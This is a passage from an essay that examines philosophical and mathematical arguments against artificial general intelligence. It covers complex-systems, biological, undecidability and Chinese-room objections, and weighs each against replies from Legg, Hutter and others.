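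His predictions have turned out badly. In 1965 he reported that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Chess has fixed rules, so his loss is weak evidence about whether programs can pick out what is relevant in everyday life. A better test is the kind of puzzle that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed to measure common sense. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so a reader has to know which facts about trophies and suitcases apply. By 2019 language models answered more than 90 per cent of these puzzles correctly, which refutes the claim that a program without a body can't pick out what is relevant in such cases. The score doesn't show whether anything matters to the program in the way that things matter to someone with a body and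 a life.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that the obstacle is mathematical. Their argument has roughly these steps.

1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers need a mathematical model that reproduces what the human mind does, whether they write it down or a computer learns it from data.
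2. Minds, languages and societies are complex systems. They change their own parts and rules as they go, they have no clear boundary, and their past is not a representative sample of their future.
3. Mathematical models give adequate predictions only for simpler systems, or for limited aspects of complex ones.
4. So nobody will build such a machine.

In this argument, induction and prediction are the steps that may be impossible, both for a machine meant to resemble a mind and for one that has to deal with people. Landgrebe and Smith therefore hold that machines will master neither human language nor social interaction, although they accept that machines can be very useful at narrower tasks.

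The first premise is too strong. Legg points out that simulating a brain requires reproducing its basic units and their connections correctly, but not understanding the behaviour that results. Researchers often build simulations precisely to study behaviour they don't yet understand. A machine also doesn't have to resemble a brain. Hutter concedes that a model of human intelligence would probably be messy, but he wants to define ideal rational behaviour, and he thinks a simple definition is possible. His analogy is the rule z → z² + c, which squares a number, adds a constant and repeats. This one-line rule produces endlessly intricate fractal patterns.

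A different weakness of the third premise is that it also applies to people. Nobody has an accurate model of a society, or even of a friend, yet people hold conversations and run businesses. A machine could therefore be as intelligent as we are while predicting people no better than we do.

Solomonoff's theorem gives a further reply, because it does not require the past to be a representative sample of the future. The source can change its behaviour any number of times, provided that some program can compute its probabilities. But the guarantee gets weaker as the source gets harder to describe. If a description of a society took a trillion bits, the theorem would allow about 35 trillion forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more, and no agent lives long enough to benefit from that guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith are right that no theorem guarantees good forecasts of complex systems within a lifetime,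 but this doesn't make such forecasts impossible or show how well a particular system will do.

Only testing can show whether a machine can hold a convincing conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a particular persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. This result contradicts the claim that machines can't hold a convincing short conversation. But Landgrebe and Smith mean far more by mastering a language than five minutes of chat. They could accept the result and still deny that a machine can keep up a friendship or negotiate a treaty.

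### Possibilities that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has long argued that no list of uses for a screwdriver could ever be complete and that no procedure generates all of them. One can turn screws with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick and spear a fish. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), which he wrote with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Johannes Jaeger, applies this idea to AI. It argues that an algorithm works within a space of possibilities that somebody has fixed beforehand, while organisms keep finding possibilities outside any such space because they have to keep themselves alive and therefore have goals of their own. It concludes that no algorithm can be generally intelligent in the way that organisms are.

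Jaeger and four colleagues took this further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). Before anyone can calculate, someone must turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem. They argue that this step can't itself be a calculation, and that organisms manage it because they can die and so have something at stake. The statistician Leonard Savage had made a similar distinction between small and large worlds. In Walker's summary, you can look before you leap in a small world, but in a large one you have to cross each bridge when you come to it. Savage thought that Bayesian decision theory makes sense only in small worlds. If he was right, Hutter's whole chain is in doubt, because AIXI treats the largest world there is as a small one, with all its hypotheses in place before it makes any observations.

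But Hutter's theory has a good answer to the screwdriver argument. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that describe how the world responds to actions, so nobody has to list what objects are for. A program that describes metal, wood, water and fish well enough already implies what happens when someone thrusts a sharp point at a fish. Nobody has to list the uses as actions either. If a robot arm can make 10 movements at each of 100 steps, it has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of movements. These include every use of a screwdriver that the arm could carry out in that time, whether or not anybody has a word for it. The number of sequences is therefore finite, even though the list of ways to describe the uses may be endless. The remaining problem is to search the sequences for useful ones.

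For agents that people can build, the critics are partly right. Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so any real machine has blind spots. This would separate machines from organisms only if organisms had no such blind spots, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have not shown that. If Deutsch is right about universality, a computer could in principle simulate an organism along with its surroundings, and would then find whatever the organism finds. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have to deny this, and Kauffman does, because he holds that no laws determine how living things will evolve. Their argument is only as strong as the evidence for that large claim about physics.

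Machines have already found uses that their designers did not foresee. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a way of connecting transistors that would produce a regular signal. Some of the winning circuits produced no signal themselves, but used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick one up from a nearby computer, which nobody had listed as a possibility. The critics can fairly answer that the researchers chose the goal and that the circuits had no stake in reaching it. So the experiment counts against the claim that algorithms can't discover new uses, but not against the claim that only living things have goals of their own.

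Legg also addresses the common objection that an agent which can't choose its goals isn't intelligent. He doubts that people choose their own deepest goals. Someone may decide to become a scientist or a rock star, but perhaps because evolution has built in a drive for status. He calls this one possible explanation, and a controversial one. He also thinks it is probably a good idea for people to set a machine's main goal.

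### Undecidability and "The Relativity of AGI"

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar uses the theory of computation instead of biology. He argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a way of scoring them and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. He does not argue that nobody can build a generally intelligent machine. He then lists nine requirements for an AGI, such as succeeding on most tasks, learning from earlier ones and estimating how reliable its answers are, and derives several theorems from them.

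The first theorem is correct and easy to prove. An agent that does well on one task and badly on another can count as general if only the first task occurs, but not if only the second does. Leike and Hutter had found the same thing for AIXI, whose measured intelligence depends on how the test weights its environments. So anyone who calls a system generally intelligent should say which tasks they mean. Majumdar concludes that all forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a "category error", but that doesn't follow, because a forecaster can name the tasks.

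The fragility theorem is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as an AGI. But suppose the agent may fail on up to 5 per cent of tasks and currently fails on none. If one task in a hundred is replaced by one it can't do, it still succeeds on 99 per cent and so still qualifies. The proof works only for changes larger than the permitted 5 per cent, and a tiny change can disqualify only an agent that is already at the limit.

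Another theorem, about robustness, is false as stated. The robustness requirement is that slight changes to the tasks, such as rephrasing a question, should worsen the agent's performance on no more than a small permitted share of them. According to the theorem, the agent violates this requirement if there is any chance that a task will go worse. But if the permitted share is 5 per cent and performance worsens on 1 per cent of tasks, the agent meets the requirement. The last line of the proof would be valid only if the permitted share were zero.

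The main result is that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. Majumdar derives this from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem. Suppose such a program existed. For any program X, a programmer could write an agent that runs X to the end and then behaves exactly like a known AGI. This agent would be an AGI if and only if X stops, so the program that identifies AGIs would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

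But Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget of time and computation. An agent that waits for X to finish exceeds its budget if X runs too long, and an examiner can discover this by running the agent until the time is up. If there are 1000 tasks limited to one hour each, the examiner can watch the agent attempt all of them in 1000 hours. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, so it does not apply to agents with a deadline. With infinitely many tasks, the examiner could still estimate the success rate from a large sample, and would be unsure only about agents very close to the pass mark.

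Even for agents without a deadline, Rice's theorem rules out less than Majumdar suggests. He concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successors, is "ill-posed" if the system has to certify that each successor is an AGI. But the theorem excludes only a method that gives the right verdict on every possible program. Programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, although no method can decide this for every program. Similarly, a system could accept only the successors it can prove have the properties it needs, and reject the rest, including some good ones. It could also test successors and accept some risk of error.

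This paper is about recognising intelligence, not producing it, so it does not undermine any of the four steps. Its most useful point is that a score on a set of tasks is evidence about those tasks and others like them.

### Performance and understanding

No test result could refute some of these objections. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers that a native speaker might give. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise give all the right answers and understand nothing. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The table would be impossible to build, since covering every 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 1000 words would take 10³⁰⁰ entries, but Block used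 it to argue that good answers alone don't show intelligence, because the machine would have none.

Legg gives both the same answer. He wants machines that succeed in a wide range of environments, and he doesn't care whether they use a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. If understanding affects performance, then a broad enough test of performance is partly a test of understanding. If it doesn't, then understanding is irrelevant to his purpose, and he isn't sure what the word would mean. He says the same about consciousness, creativity, emotion and free will, and adds that he isn't denying that they exist.

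Legg compares those who insist on a human standard for intelligence with the astronomer Simon Newcomb, an outspoken sceptic about heavier-than-air flight. As Legg tells it, Newcomb accepted that aeroplanes moved through the air at great speed but refused to call this flying, because birds did something quite different. Everyone else extended the word to cover aeroplanes, and Legg expects the same to happen with "intelligence" and machines. He regards belief in a special human ingredient that no machine could have as a form of vitalism, the old idea that living things run on a force unknown to physics.

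The comparison with flying works for skills but is less convincing for understanding and consciousness, because people don't value these only for what they achieve. Someone who learns that a friend's letters all came from Block's table has lost something, even if every letter was kind and well written. Legg could fairly reply that he never set out to define friendship, but then he has set Searle's question aside without answering it.

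Test results can therefore settle only some of these disputes. Legg reports in his thesis that many people outside the field believed machines could do only what their programmers had thought of and could never surpass them. Programs that played chess and backgammon better than their makers had already refuted that, and by 2007 a checkers program could play a provably perfect game. Deutsch's claim is harder to test, because he holds that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, so no success at an existing kind of task would count against him. Refuting him would take a machine that produced a new and good explanation of something like dark matter, and people would also have to agree that the explanation was the machine's own. Searle's argument allows for perfect performance, so someone who accepts it can grant that all four of Hutter's steps have exact solutions and still reject Hutter's starting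 point, that intelligence is a matter of reaching goals.
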